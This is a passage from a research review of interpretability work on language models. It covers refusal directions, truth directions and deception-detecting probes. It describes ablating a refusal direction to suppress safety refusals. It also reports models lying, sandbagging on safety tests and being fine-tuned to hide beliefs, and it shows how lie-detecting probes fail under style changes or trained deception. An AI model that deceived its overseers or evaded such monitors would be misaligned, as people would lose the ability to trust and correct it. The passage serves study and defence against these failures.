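The tests covered subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each subspace was computed from 200 pairs of contrasting examples by one of three methods. Clustering sorts the differences between the two examples in each pair into *k* groups and averages each group, so one group gives the ordinary difference in means. Principal component analysis takes the directions along which the differences vary most around their average. Singular value decomposition is similar but does not subtract the average first.

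For refusal of harmful requests, one dimension was nearly as good as five at inducing refusal and was enough to suppress it. All three methods found a direction that worked in Qwen, but principal component analysis failed in Llama. This failure is not very surprising, because principal component analysis begins by subtracting the average difference, which is what a difference in means measures. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety refusal is one-dimensional in their sense, but that several distinct directions can control it. Both can be true because they define dimensionality as the number of directions a researcher needs, which can be smaller than the number that would work.

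They then studied refusal on instruction by telling the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones such as a question about the difference between nuclear fission and fusion. Even five dimensions did not reliably control these refusals. Ablation left them in place in Llama and made the text incoherent in Qwen. The subspace from safety refusal also did little to suppress them. This agrees with Joad and colleagues' finding that removing a safety direction leaves many other refusals intact.

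However, the failure does not show that refusal on instruction needs more than five dimensions, because the methods may have missed a subspace that works. Wang and colleagues also used different contrasts for the two kinds of refusal. For safety refusal, they compared activations on harmful and harmless requests, before any reply. For refusal on instruction, they compared activations after refusing and helpful replies to the same request. Those activations may represent that a refusal has just occurred, rather than the decision to refuse. Also, a model that declines to explain fission because it was told to is following an instruction, so stopping it may require interfering with its general ability to follow instructions. That would fit the incoherent text from Qwen.

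### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent harm or danger. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B by examining harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

Zhao and colleagues compared the activations in these cases with the average activations for refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped mainly by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model answered still resembled other harmful requests. At the last token before the reply, they grouped mainly by refusal. The researchers took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine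 similarity of only about 0.1.

Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, refusals reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, but the harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. These results can't show whether the two directions do different things, since a model that misclassifies a harmless request as harmful will also refuse it.

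The reply-inversion test solves this problem by reversing what the answers mean. The researchers give the model a request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and ask whether it could cause harm. They tell the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. "No" normally signals refusal, but here it means the request is harmless. A direction for harmfulness should therefore push the answer towards "Certainly", while a direction that only makes the model refuse should push it towards "No". The results for Qwen2 were as follows.

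| Request | Intervention | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmfulness direction added | Shifts from "No" to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Refusal direction added | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | Harmfulness direction subtracted | Shifts from "Certainly" to "No" |
| Harmful | Refusal direction subtracted | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

Zhao and colleagues got similar results in their other models. They also found that subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly". If the direction represented harmfulness, subtracting it should have made "No" more likely. Subtracting it seems instead to have pushed the model towards an agreeable reply, regardless of its meaning.

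This is good evidence that the two directions have different effects, but it doesn't show which one earlier studies had found. In Gemma 2, Joad and colleagues compared the usual direction, which runs from answered harmless requests to refused harmful ones, with a direction from answered harmless requests to wrongly refused harmless ones, so that only the refusal differed. The cosine between them was about 0.10. If the usual direction mainly represented refusal, the two should have been much closer. The estimate relies on few wrongly refused requests, and Zhao and colleagues found that such requests grouped with refused harmful ones in their models. Still, the low cosine suggests that a contrast between harmful and harmless requests can capture a good deal of harmfulness, even just before the reply.

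### Follow-ups in other models

Reblitz-Richardson looked for the same separation in GPT-OSS 20B. The harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction had a cosine similarity of 0.16 with a refusal direction from a later token. When both directions came from the end of the instruction, the similarity was 0.98, partly because the two contrasts used overlapping examples there. During the model's written reasoning, it was about 0.5. Since the similarity depends so much on where researchers measure it, the low values in GPT-OSS and Llama 2 are weak evidence of separate representations, and the reply-inversion test is stronger evidence.

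That test has given mixed results so far. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering along the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the model's judgements. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reversed 23% at first, but none when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test and included random directions of the same length as a control.

Reblitz-Richardson also studied what information determines refusal, mainly in OLMo 3 7B, using pairs of closely matched requests that the model judged differently on moral grounds. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the activations from one request to the other and measured how much of the full effect on refusal this reproduced. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 33%. Copying a broader subspace of moral content, with up to 16 dimensions, reproduced at most 27% of the effect on refusal but 66% of the effect on the model's moral judgement.

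Refusal in OLMo therefore seems to use information about harm but little of the model's other moral knowledge, which is the basis for the paper's title. But there were only 42 pairs, and the overall difference between refusal and judgement was not statistically clear. Even in OLMo, the harm direction explains only a third of the effect on refusal.

Results differ in other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the broad moral subspace reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal, compared with 59% for the harm direction. Removing the refusal direction from Llama also reduced the accuracy of its moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions did not. In OLMo, removing the refusal direction stopped the model's few refusals but left its moral judgement almost unchanged. The result for Qwen2.5 7B was inconclusive, and the evidence for GPT-OSS is only correlational. "The refusal direction" may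 therefore represent a narrow harm signal in one model and a broader moral assessment in another.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts reasoning model for English and Indian languages. They computed a harm direction from the prompts and a refusal direction from the difference between replies that refused and those that complied. The two directions were nearly perpendicular at every layer, with absolute cosines of at most 0.10. In the middle of the network, the harm direction was almost the same across languages, with cosines of about 0.90 between English and the five Indian languages tested.

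Adding the harm direction at every step of the reply made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same length changed about 13% of the harmful cases. Adding the harm direction in a single step raised the chance of refusal in nearby layers, but the effect faded before the output. The refusal direction induced refusal in at most one of five trials.

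This last result seems to conflict with that of Zhao and colleagues, whose refusal direction induced refusal better than their harmfulness direction did. The difference may come from where each study took its refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues took theirs from just before the reply, whereas Kompella and Mahajan took theirs from the point where the model gave its verdict, so it may represent the result of a decision already made in earlier layers. Five trials are also too few to rule out a moderate effect. In both studies, a harmfulness direction could cause refusal without pointing the same way as the refusal direction, as one would expect if the model assesses harmfulness before deciding whether to refuse.

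### Which of the four claims hold?

The table sets out what each study supports. "Not tested" means that the study did not address the claim directly.

| Study | One direction suffices | One is necessary | One is unique | One explains the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for overtly harmful requests | Not tested | Not tested |
| Joad and colleagues | Yes, with an exception in Qwen | No, many refusals of unanswerable requests remain | No | No, other latents shape the refusal |
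| Wang and colleagues | Yes, for safety refusal | Yes for safety refusal, no for refusal on instruction | No | Not tested |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | Yes | Several directions mediate refusal | No | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Not tested | No | No, harmfulness is separate |
| Reblitz-Richardson | Not tested | Yes, in OLMo | Not tested | No, and the inputs differ by model |
| Kompella and Mahajan | Partly, for the harm direction | Not tested | Not tested | No, detecting harm is separate |

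The refusal direction was never likely to be unique, since any direction close enough to an effective one will also have some effect. But everything that makes a model refuse may still act through one final direction. This would fit the finding that 11 directions in Gemma have similar effects, and that removing one direction from some chat models stops nearly all refusals of harmful requests. The independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found count against it, as does Wang and colleagues' failure to suppress refusals that a model was instructed to make. A proper test would require finding a direction whose removal stops every kind of refusal in a model, including instructed ones, while the model can still follow other instructions.

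## Do models have a direction for the truth of a statement?

Models have a direction for the truth of simple facts such as "The city of Paris is in France", at least in the middle and later layers of the open models that researchers have tested. This one direction separates true statements from false ones across many topics, with or without the word "not". It often fails on statements that take counting or several steps of arithmetic to judge. Researchers also have a harder time saying what this direction represents than they did with refusal, because they can see a refusal in the model's reply but can't see a belief there.

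A probe that sorts statements correctly might track whether a statement is true, whether the model takes it to be true, or whether people usually say such things. All three agree on "Paris is in France", so only statements on which they differ can tell them apart:

| Statement | True? | Does the model take it to be true? | Usually said? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is not in Germany | Yes | Yes | No |
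| Medieval scholars thought the Earth was flat | No | No, if it has learned better | Yes |
| An obscure fact that the model has wrong | Yes | No | No |

A model gets information about what is true only from its training and its input text, so a direction can track truth only as far as the model represents the facts correctly.

### Searching without labels

Most probes need people to label the examples, and people make mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth from its logic alone. They wrote each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the model's activation for each version. One version must be true and the other false. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a linear probe that turns the two activations into probabilities of being true,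 *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

consistency loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 meets this condition, but its confidence loss is 0.25. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 also have a consistency loss of zero, and their confidence loss is 0.01. Training therefore pushes the probe to assign a high probability of being true to one version of the statement and a low probability to the other.

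Neither loss depends on the right answers, which leaves two problems. The probe might just detect which version ends in "Yes". Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions, and likewise for "No". The method also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so they scored both readings and kept the better one, which makes 50% the lowest possible accuracy.

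"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six models on ten sets of questions about topics such as film reviews, news and common sense. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five of the models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The averages exclude the sixth model because it had been trained on most of these question sets. CCS reached only 61.7% on GPT-J, the only model with the same basic architecture as current chat models.

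Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping a model would imitate the errors while still representing the right answer. In one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed at about 83%. But the models behaved much the same when the added questions had correct answers, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. The result is therefore not clear evidence that UnifiedQA represented right answers while imitating wrong ones.

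The consistency loss may not contribute much to the accuracy either. Burns and colleagues reached 70.1% without it, using only the direction along which the differences between paired activations varied most. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) therefore suggests that much of the accuracy comes from the paired examples. The pairs help only if truth is the most prominent remaining difference within them, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that it may not be.

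### Steering towards truthful answers

If a model represents the truth but writes something else, moving its activations along the truth direction might correct its answers. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel et al., 2023) tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. On these questions, a direction that represented what people usually say rather than the truth would lead to wrong answers.

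A model's attention step consists of many parallel units called heads, each of which adds a vector to the residual stream. Li and colleagues trained a probe on every head of LLaMA-7B to distinguish true from false answers. Many probes did no better than guessing, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. They report that the probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. This comparison favors the probes, because they would get 50% by guessing, whereas a model that writes its own answer would not.

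They then steered the most accurate heads while the model wrote. Their main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, since a model could be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment". The score rose from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, and from 51.5% to 74.0% for Vicuna, a similar model. Vicuna's share of truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but these figures imply that its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%.

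The score depended heavily on the choice of direction. In LLaMA-7B, the difference in means raised it from 30.5% to 42.3%, while the probe's weights raised it to 34.8%, CCS to 33.4% and random directions to 31.2%. As with sentiment, the direction that best sorts examples differed from the one that best changes the output.

Li and colleagues also applied the directions from TruthfulQA to three multiple-choice tests of general knowledge. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. These gains suggest that the directions apply a little to ordinary facts, but much of the effect on TruthfulQA may come from something more specific, such as a cautious way of answering. When both methods used 5% of the TruthfulQA questions, a prompt with worked examples scored 49.5% and steering scored 43.5%.

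### The trouble with "not"

A truth direction should work on "The Earth doesn't orbit the Sun" as well as on "The Earth orbits the Sun". *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested this with probes modelled on those of Azaria and Mitchell (2023), small neural networks trained on labelled statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics. In LLaMA 30B, the probes classified 81% to 83% of unseen scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer. On negated versions of such facts, they got only 37% to 41% right.

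The probes did worse than guessing, which would have given about 50%, so they tended to get negated statements backwards rather than just being confused by the new wording. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on negated facts rose to between 53% and 60%, still far below the probes' accuracy on ordinary statements.

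CCS did no better in their tests. Using pairs of simple statements and their negations, they trained probes that had very low losses but only 50% to 57% accuracy. At the last layer, the probe assigned an average probability of truth of 0.97 to affirmative statements and 0.04 to negated ones. It had learned to detect "not", which is enough to satisfy both losses. Their set-up may have contributed to this failure, because these probes had an extra layer between input and output. Subtracting each group's average activation from its members gives affirmative and negated statements the same average score along every direction, which makes them much harder for a linear probe to tell apart. Later researchers who trained linear CCS probes on similar pairs in newer models got much better results.

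Levinstein and Herrmann's main objection is that logical consistency cannot single out truth, because many other properties are just as consistent. For example, the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed" also add up to 1, so a probe for that property could have zero loss.

Labels have a different weakness, because researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of. This excludes "France is hexagonal" and most claims about the effects of a minimum wage. Among the uncontroversial statements that remain, the true ones are nearly the same as those that are verifiable online, found in textbooks or socially acceptable to assert, so a probe may detect one of these properties instead of truth. More data can rule out some of these alternatives, but not all. This matters because truth probes are meant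 to judge statements that people can't easily check.

### Cities, translations and numbers

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, answered part of this objection with cleaner data and a causal test. They used templates to write thousands of simple statements about city locations, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with negated and combined versions. They studied three sizes of Llama 2.

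They first looked for the activations that affect whether the model judges a statement to be true. They gave it the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" to judge, and swapped in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", one token and layer at a time. Swaps at the end of the statement made the answer "TRUE" more likely. They took their directions from there because a summary of the whole statement would be available at that point.

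In the two larger models, the directions also worked on statements quite different from the training data. Probes trained only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. The training data had to contain both "larger than" and "smaller than". Adding negated city statements to the ordinary ones also helped.

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the probes only detected likely text, since true statements are usually more likely than false ones. For the city statements, the correlation between truth and the probability Llama 2 70B assigned to the text was 0.85. For negated city statements it was −0.63, because the most likely country after "Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. They trained another probe on text that was neither true nor false and ended in a likely or an unlikely word.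 This probe did worse than chance on some of the sets where truth and likelihood are negatively correlated, so the truth probes must have used something besides likelihood.

The causal test shifted activations along each direction while the model judged whether statements about Spanish translations were true. It measured how much of the normal gap between the model's verdicts on true and false statements the shift reproduced. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model treated false statements like true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-in-means direction from ordinary and negated city statements scored 0.85 for making false statements seem true and 0.97 for making true ones seem false. The direction given by the probe's weights scored only 0.33 and 0.52.

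This is good evidence that the model uses the direction, and that a direction from geography also affects judgements about vocabulary. It is weaker evidence that the direction represents truth. The direction for likely text also scored 0.70 and 0.54, even though that text had no truth value. The test used only unnegated translations, for which truth and likelihood correlated at 0.95, so a direction for either could produce the result. A causal test on negated statements would have separated truth from likelihood better. Marks and Tegmark also accept that their simple statements can't distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

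### A second direction that flips

Marks and Tegmark found that probes needed negated examples, but not exactly why. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain it with two directions. The general truth direction points from false to true for all statements. The second one points from false to true for affirmative statements, but from true to false for negated ones. They model an activation *a* as

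a ≈ m + t·g + t·s·f

where *m* is the average activation for the topic, *g* lies along the general direction and *f* along the one that flips. The number *t* is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *s* is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones.

An example with two-dimensional activations shows how a probe can get negations backwards. Let *m* be (0, 0), *g* be (3, 0) and *f* be (0, 4). "Paris is in France" then has the activation (3, 4), and "Paris is in Germany" has (−3, −4). If we use only these affirmative statements, the difference in means is (6, 8), and dividing by its length gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8).

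| Statement | True? | Activation | Score, affirmative-only direction | Score, general direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (3, 4) | 5 | 3 |
| Paris is in Germany | No | (−3, −4) | −5 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Germany | Yes | (3, −4) | −1.4 | 3 |
| Paris is not in France | No | (−3, 4) | 1.4 | −3 |

The affirmative-only direction has an AUROC of 1 on affirmative statements and 0 on negated ones. If we include all four statements, the true ones average (3, 0) and the false ones average (−3, 0). The flipping component cancels out, so the difference in means gives the general direction.

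The reversal happens because *f* is longer than *g*. When the two are perpendicular, the score of a true negated statement has the same sign as the squared length of *g* minus the squared length of *f*, which here is 9 − 16 and so negative. If *f* had length 2, the affirmative-only direction would sort the negations correctly, though less clearly. The flipping component could represent how closely two things are associated, as Marks and Tegmark suggested. Paris and France are closely associated in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first statement is true.

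Bürger and colleagues tested their account on six topics, using layer 12 of Llama 3 8B. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.98 on affirmative and negated statements together. When they left one topic out of training and tested on it, the general direction's AUROC stayed close to 1. The flipping direction's AUROC was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. Including German translations and statements joined with "and" or "or" did not add a prominent third direction. They found a similar pair of directions in versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral.

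An ordinary linear probe does about as well as the paper's own classifier, which uses the general direction, when it is given the same balanced training data. On unseen topics, the probe labelled 94.6% of statements correctly, the classifier 93.9% and CCS 84.8%.

Models also have narrower, topic-specific features that correlate with truth. After Bürger and colleagues removed the two directions, a new probe could still tell true from false statements about cities, though it failed on other topics. A classifier can have a bad threshold even when the direction is good. In one test, their classifier mislabelled about 200 city statements, all of them false, although the general direction separated the true and false ones perfectly.

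### What changes from layer to layer

Bürger and colleagues studied one layer in each model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained probes at every layer of four chat models. Two were Llama models and two were Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used six factual tasks about the locations of cities and three arithmetic tasks. The last column gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, when they tested each probe on the task it was trained on.

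| Task | What the statement contains | Where truth becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | Early to middle layers |
| F1 | One negated fact | Early to middle layers |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Early to middle layers |
| F3 | How many of two cities are in a country | Early to middle layers |
| F4 | How many of five cities are in a country | Late layers, less accurately |
| F5 | Two such counts over six cities | Late layers, less accurately |
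| A1, A2, A3 | Equations with one, two or three operations | Late layers, less accurately with more operations |

A probe trained on single facts (F0) was nearly perfect on those facts from layer 4 onwards. But on negated facts its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers it handled both kinds well. Testing only one layer can therefore mislead, since the probe failed on negation at layer 8 but not at layer 20.

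The two directions of Bürger and colleagues explain the change. At layer 7, the flipping direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction had the larger share and the flipping direction's share was shrinking. These shares depend on squared lengths, so the two-number example predicts reversed scores while *f* is longer than *g*, no separation when they are equal, and correct scores once *g* is longer.

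Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in Llama 2 13B but had not offered this explanation. The directions for ordinary and negated city statements were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing. Both directions are real, but they were equally prominent at layer 12 because that layer falls in the middle of the change. In later layers, a single direction describes simple facts better.

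### Counting and arithmetic

That single direction doesn't work for every kind of statement. In layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe for single facts worked on negated and joined facts, but much less well on counts over five or more cities. Training on the harder task of counts over two cities didn't solve this, since that probe was barely better than guessing on counts over five (AUROC 0.57). A probe trained on counts over five cities reached 0.82.

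The AUROC of a probe on its own task falls from nearly 1 with two cities to about 0.8 with three, and longer lists make little further difference. With two cities, the model can check whether both are in the country without counting. Arithmetic has a similar limit. A probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

Poulis and colleagues argue that the models can do the task, since a probe trained on counts over five cities works fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.82. On this view, the models represent the truth of a count along a different direction from the truth of a simple fact. But the probe might also reach that score if a model often miscounted, and Poulis and colleagues did not check the models' own answers. Harder statements were also longer, which could affect the probes. If a model hasn't computed whether a statement is true by the last word,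 no direction there can separate true from false.

Burns and colleagues had already stated this condition in 2022: the model must be able to judge the statement, and must actually do so. A model may not check a sum if it is only reading the text. Poulis and colleagues therefore put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the probe directions found with this instruction were almost perpendicular in some layers to those found without it. Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions.

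The instruction also helped some probes generalize to other tasks. With the instruction, probes trained on equations with one or two operations had average AUROCs of 1.0 and 0.96, respectively, on the first three factual tasks. The two-operation probe transferred poorly without it. Transfer to counting over longer lists remained poor with every instruction.

Both the question and "Answer:" seem to matter. Without "Answer:", the question hardly changed the directions. When "Answer:" stayed but "Read the following sentence" or random words replaced the question, the directions still changed, though less, and transfer did not improve. One possible reason is that a model about to answer a question represents its coming "yes" or "no", which would be the same for statements about sums and statements about cities. The more general direction would then be partly a direction for the answer. The reply-inversion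 test that Zhao and colleagues used for refusal could check this, by asking the model to answer "no" when a statement is correct.

### From truth to belief

Even a probe that was always right would not necessarily show what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare it to a man who predicts share prices accurately by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not the uncle's opinions, and the uncle doesn't use them when he buys shares.

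Harding (2023) gives three conditions for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. For simple facts, the probing results satisfy the first condition. Marks and Tegmark's interventions give the best evidence for the second, at least for judging translations. Neither Bürger and colleagues nor Poulis and colleagues tested whether changing activations along the directions they found changes what the model does.

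The evidence for the third condition is thin because of how researchers choose their statements. Marks and Tegmark used facts that the models had very likely learned, so that gaps in knowledge wouldn't obscure the results. In their data, what is true therefore almost never differs from what the model represents as true. A two-class probe also has to classify a statement as true or false even if the model has no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, propose probes with more than two classes, partly to address what they see as flawed assumptions in earlier methods.

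A direct test would use facts that a model consistently gets wrong. If the activations for its wrong answers fall on the "true" side, the direction tracks what the model treats as true. The errors would have to be specific to the model, because a model that repeats a popular misconception may only be representing what people usually say.

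## Do truth directions reveal when a model itself says something false?

Probes based on truth directions detect most of the lies that models tell when prompted to deceive, but they do much worse on lies that agree with a user's mistaken opinion and on lies that models learned in training. Over a long conversation, the direction can reverse for statements about the topic under discussion. These failures occur partly because models make false statements for different reasons, and in some cases the model may not represent the statement as false.

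### Four causes of a false statement

Suppose a model tells a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The model may have learned the wrong fact, or it may be lying. It could also be playing a character who is bad at geography, or deferring to a user who has just said that the capital is Sydney. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. For practical purposes, *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) takes a model's belief to be whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie.

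| Cause | What the model may represent | What an ideal truth probe would show |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The statement is true | True |
| Lie | The statement is false | False |
| Role | True for the character, false in reality, or both | Depends on which of these the direction represents |
| Deference | Its own answer, the user's answer, or both | Depends on which answer the direction represents |

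The causes can overlap. A deferential answer is also a lie if the model still represents Canberra as the right answer. Role-play can turn into something like an error, because a prompt to play a character may lead the model to sincerely adopt the false belief, as Cooney and colleagues warn.

A truth probe cannot catch a model's errors and may miss its lies. Researchers trained the probes in the previous section on statements that the model only read, and a model may represent the falsity of its own answers differently. Older honesty tests do little to show whether probes detect lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) points out that tests such as TruthfulQA often conflate a lack of knowledge with deception.

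### Probes for the intention to deceive

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a probe to detect an intention to deceive rather than the falsity of a statement. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how Goldowsky-Dill's team gave the model each of a set of simple facts twice, as if it were the model's own reply. One copy followed an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, and the other followed an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learned to use the model's activations to distinguish the two cases. The team left out the last five tokens of each reply, so the text broke off at a point like "The blue whale is the..." and the probe could not learn from whether the statement was true.

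The probe worked well on scenarios very different from its training data, with an AUROC above 0.96 when models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. The study reported that the probe detected at least 96% of lies at a threshold that flagged only 1% of ordinary replies.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that last figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores a reply by averaging its token scores, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores, pooled across all the ordinary replies. With the threshold set from the averages, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in a set of role-playing scenarios, down from 96%. The correction doesn't change the AUROC, but it makes the probe considerably less useful for flagging lies.

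Natarajan and colleagues report that probes of this kind also often wrongly flag fiction and harmless role-play, and sometimes completely honest replies. The probes may partly distinguish factual from creative writing, perhaps because both training instructions tell the model to pretend.

Natarajan and colleagues also tested a probe trained on the original prompts on ten datasets in Gemma 2 9B, where its mean AUROC was only 0.689. The probe reached 0.984 when the prompt explicitly told the model to lie. It scored 0.518 on deliberate underperformance and 0.374, which is worse than guessing, on a set from the MASK benchmark, which pressures models to lie.

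Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the training instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer, facts and tokens accounted for little. The best all-round probe had a mean AUROC of 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the researchers picked the probes after seeing the test scores. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So some direction separates honest from deceptive replies in nearly every dataset, but a direction that works in one dataset often fails in another.

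A change in writing style alone can cause such a failure. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes that had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the writing style changed. Adding varied styles to the training data brought the mean AUROC back to about 0.98, even for styles the probe had not seen. Kumar also rejects the idea of a single deception direction, because one dimension gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80 and recovering the signal took five or more dimensions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since a linear probe on the full activation also reduces to one weighted sum, which corresponds to a single direction.

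### Lies that models learned in training

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute ran the most demanding later test. They first used 64 different prompts to encourage 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia questions that the models answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged) of 0.84. It tended to work better in more capable models.

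They then fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide various facts about themselves, producing 13 models trained to lie. One kind assumes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine endings when translating a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. To make sure these were lies, the researchers kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning stated the hidden belief. For some of the models, they also checked that the belief affected behaviour on new tasks.

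On these models, the probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.52, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.85 for prompted lies in the same base models. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so a badly placed threshold explains part of the drop in balanced accuracy.

The probe's balanced accuracy was still 0.5 when Cooney and colleagues used a prompt, rather than fine-tuning, to make an ordinary model hide the user's gender. A different probe, which reads the activations while the model answers the question "did you lie?", reached 0.85 on that prompted version but a median of only 0.65 on the trained liars. So fine-tuning seems to have hurt the second probe, whereas the first fails on this kind of lie whether the model was prompted or trained to tell it. A language model that judged the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the study included only lies that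 were visible in that reasoning.

Denying knowledge is also the hardest case in Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies that Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released in 2025. Al Zami and colleagues report that probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions are near chance on most of its seven datasets at the benchmark's threshold. In the hardest dataset, a model says that it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it does. The benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B has an AUROC of 0.12 there. The wording doesn't separate these lies from honest denials, since both can use the sentence "I do not know the answer".

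Al Zami and colleagues therefore looked for a direction that represents whether the model knows the answer. They wrote the same denial after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and took the difference in mean activations between the two sets. On identically worded denials, this direction had an AUROC of 0.79 in Llama and 0.84 in a Mistral model. However, the lies and the honest denials follow different questions, so even some random directions separate them fairly well. The 97.5th percentile for random directions was 0.73 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral. The knowledge direction narrowly exceeded this percentile in a Qwen model and did not exceed it in a Gemma model, where only 34 lies were available. With thresholds that flagged 1% of honest replies in each dataset, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies in any model.

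Some of these failures may come from the labels, since a model that contradicts an answer wrongly marked as correct may not be lying. The hazardous questions come from an existing test, and Cooney and colleagues estimate that roughly a third of its questions may have wrong or ambiguous answers. In another Liars' Bench dataset based on the same test, their automated check disagreed with 34% of the answer labels on supposed lies.

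### Spontaneous and instructed deception

A deployed model that deceives its users would normally do so without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared these two kinds of deception in Llama 3.1 70B. Every prompt contained a fact and a question about it. In the instructed cases, the prompt also told the model either to be honest or to deceive by making something up or leaving something out. In the spontaneous cases, the prompt only gave the model an incentive to deceive, and another language model judged which replies were deceptive.

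The difference-in-means directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine of 0.52 for made-up answers and 0.44 for omissions, compared with a typical chance value of 0.011. A probe trained on spontaneous deception also transferred well to instructed deception, with a balanced accuracy of 0.98. The best probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.89 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.93 for a probe trained on spontaneous examples. Probes trained to classify the type of deception transferred badly from instructed to spontaneous cases, and correctly identified only 16% of the made-up answers and 39% of the omissions.

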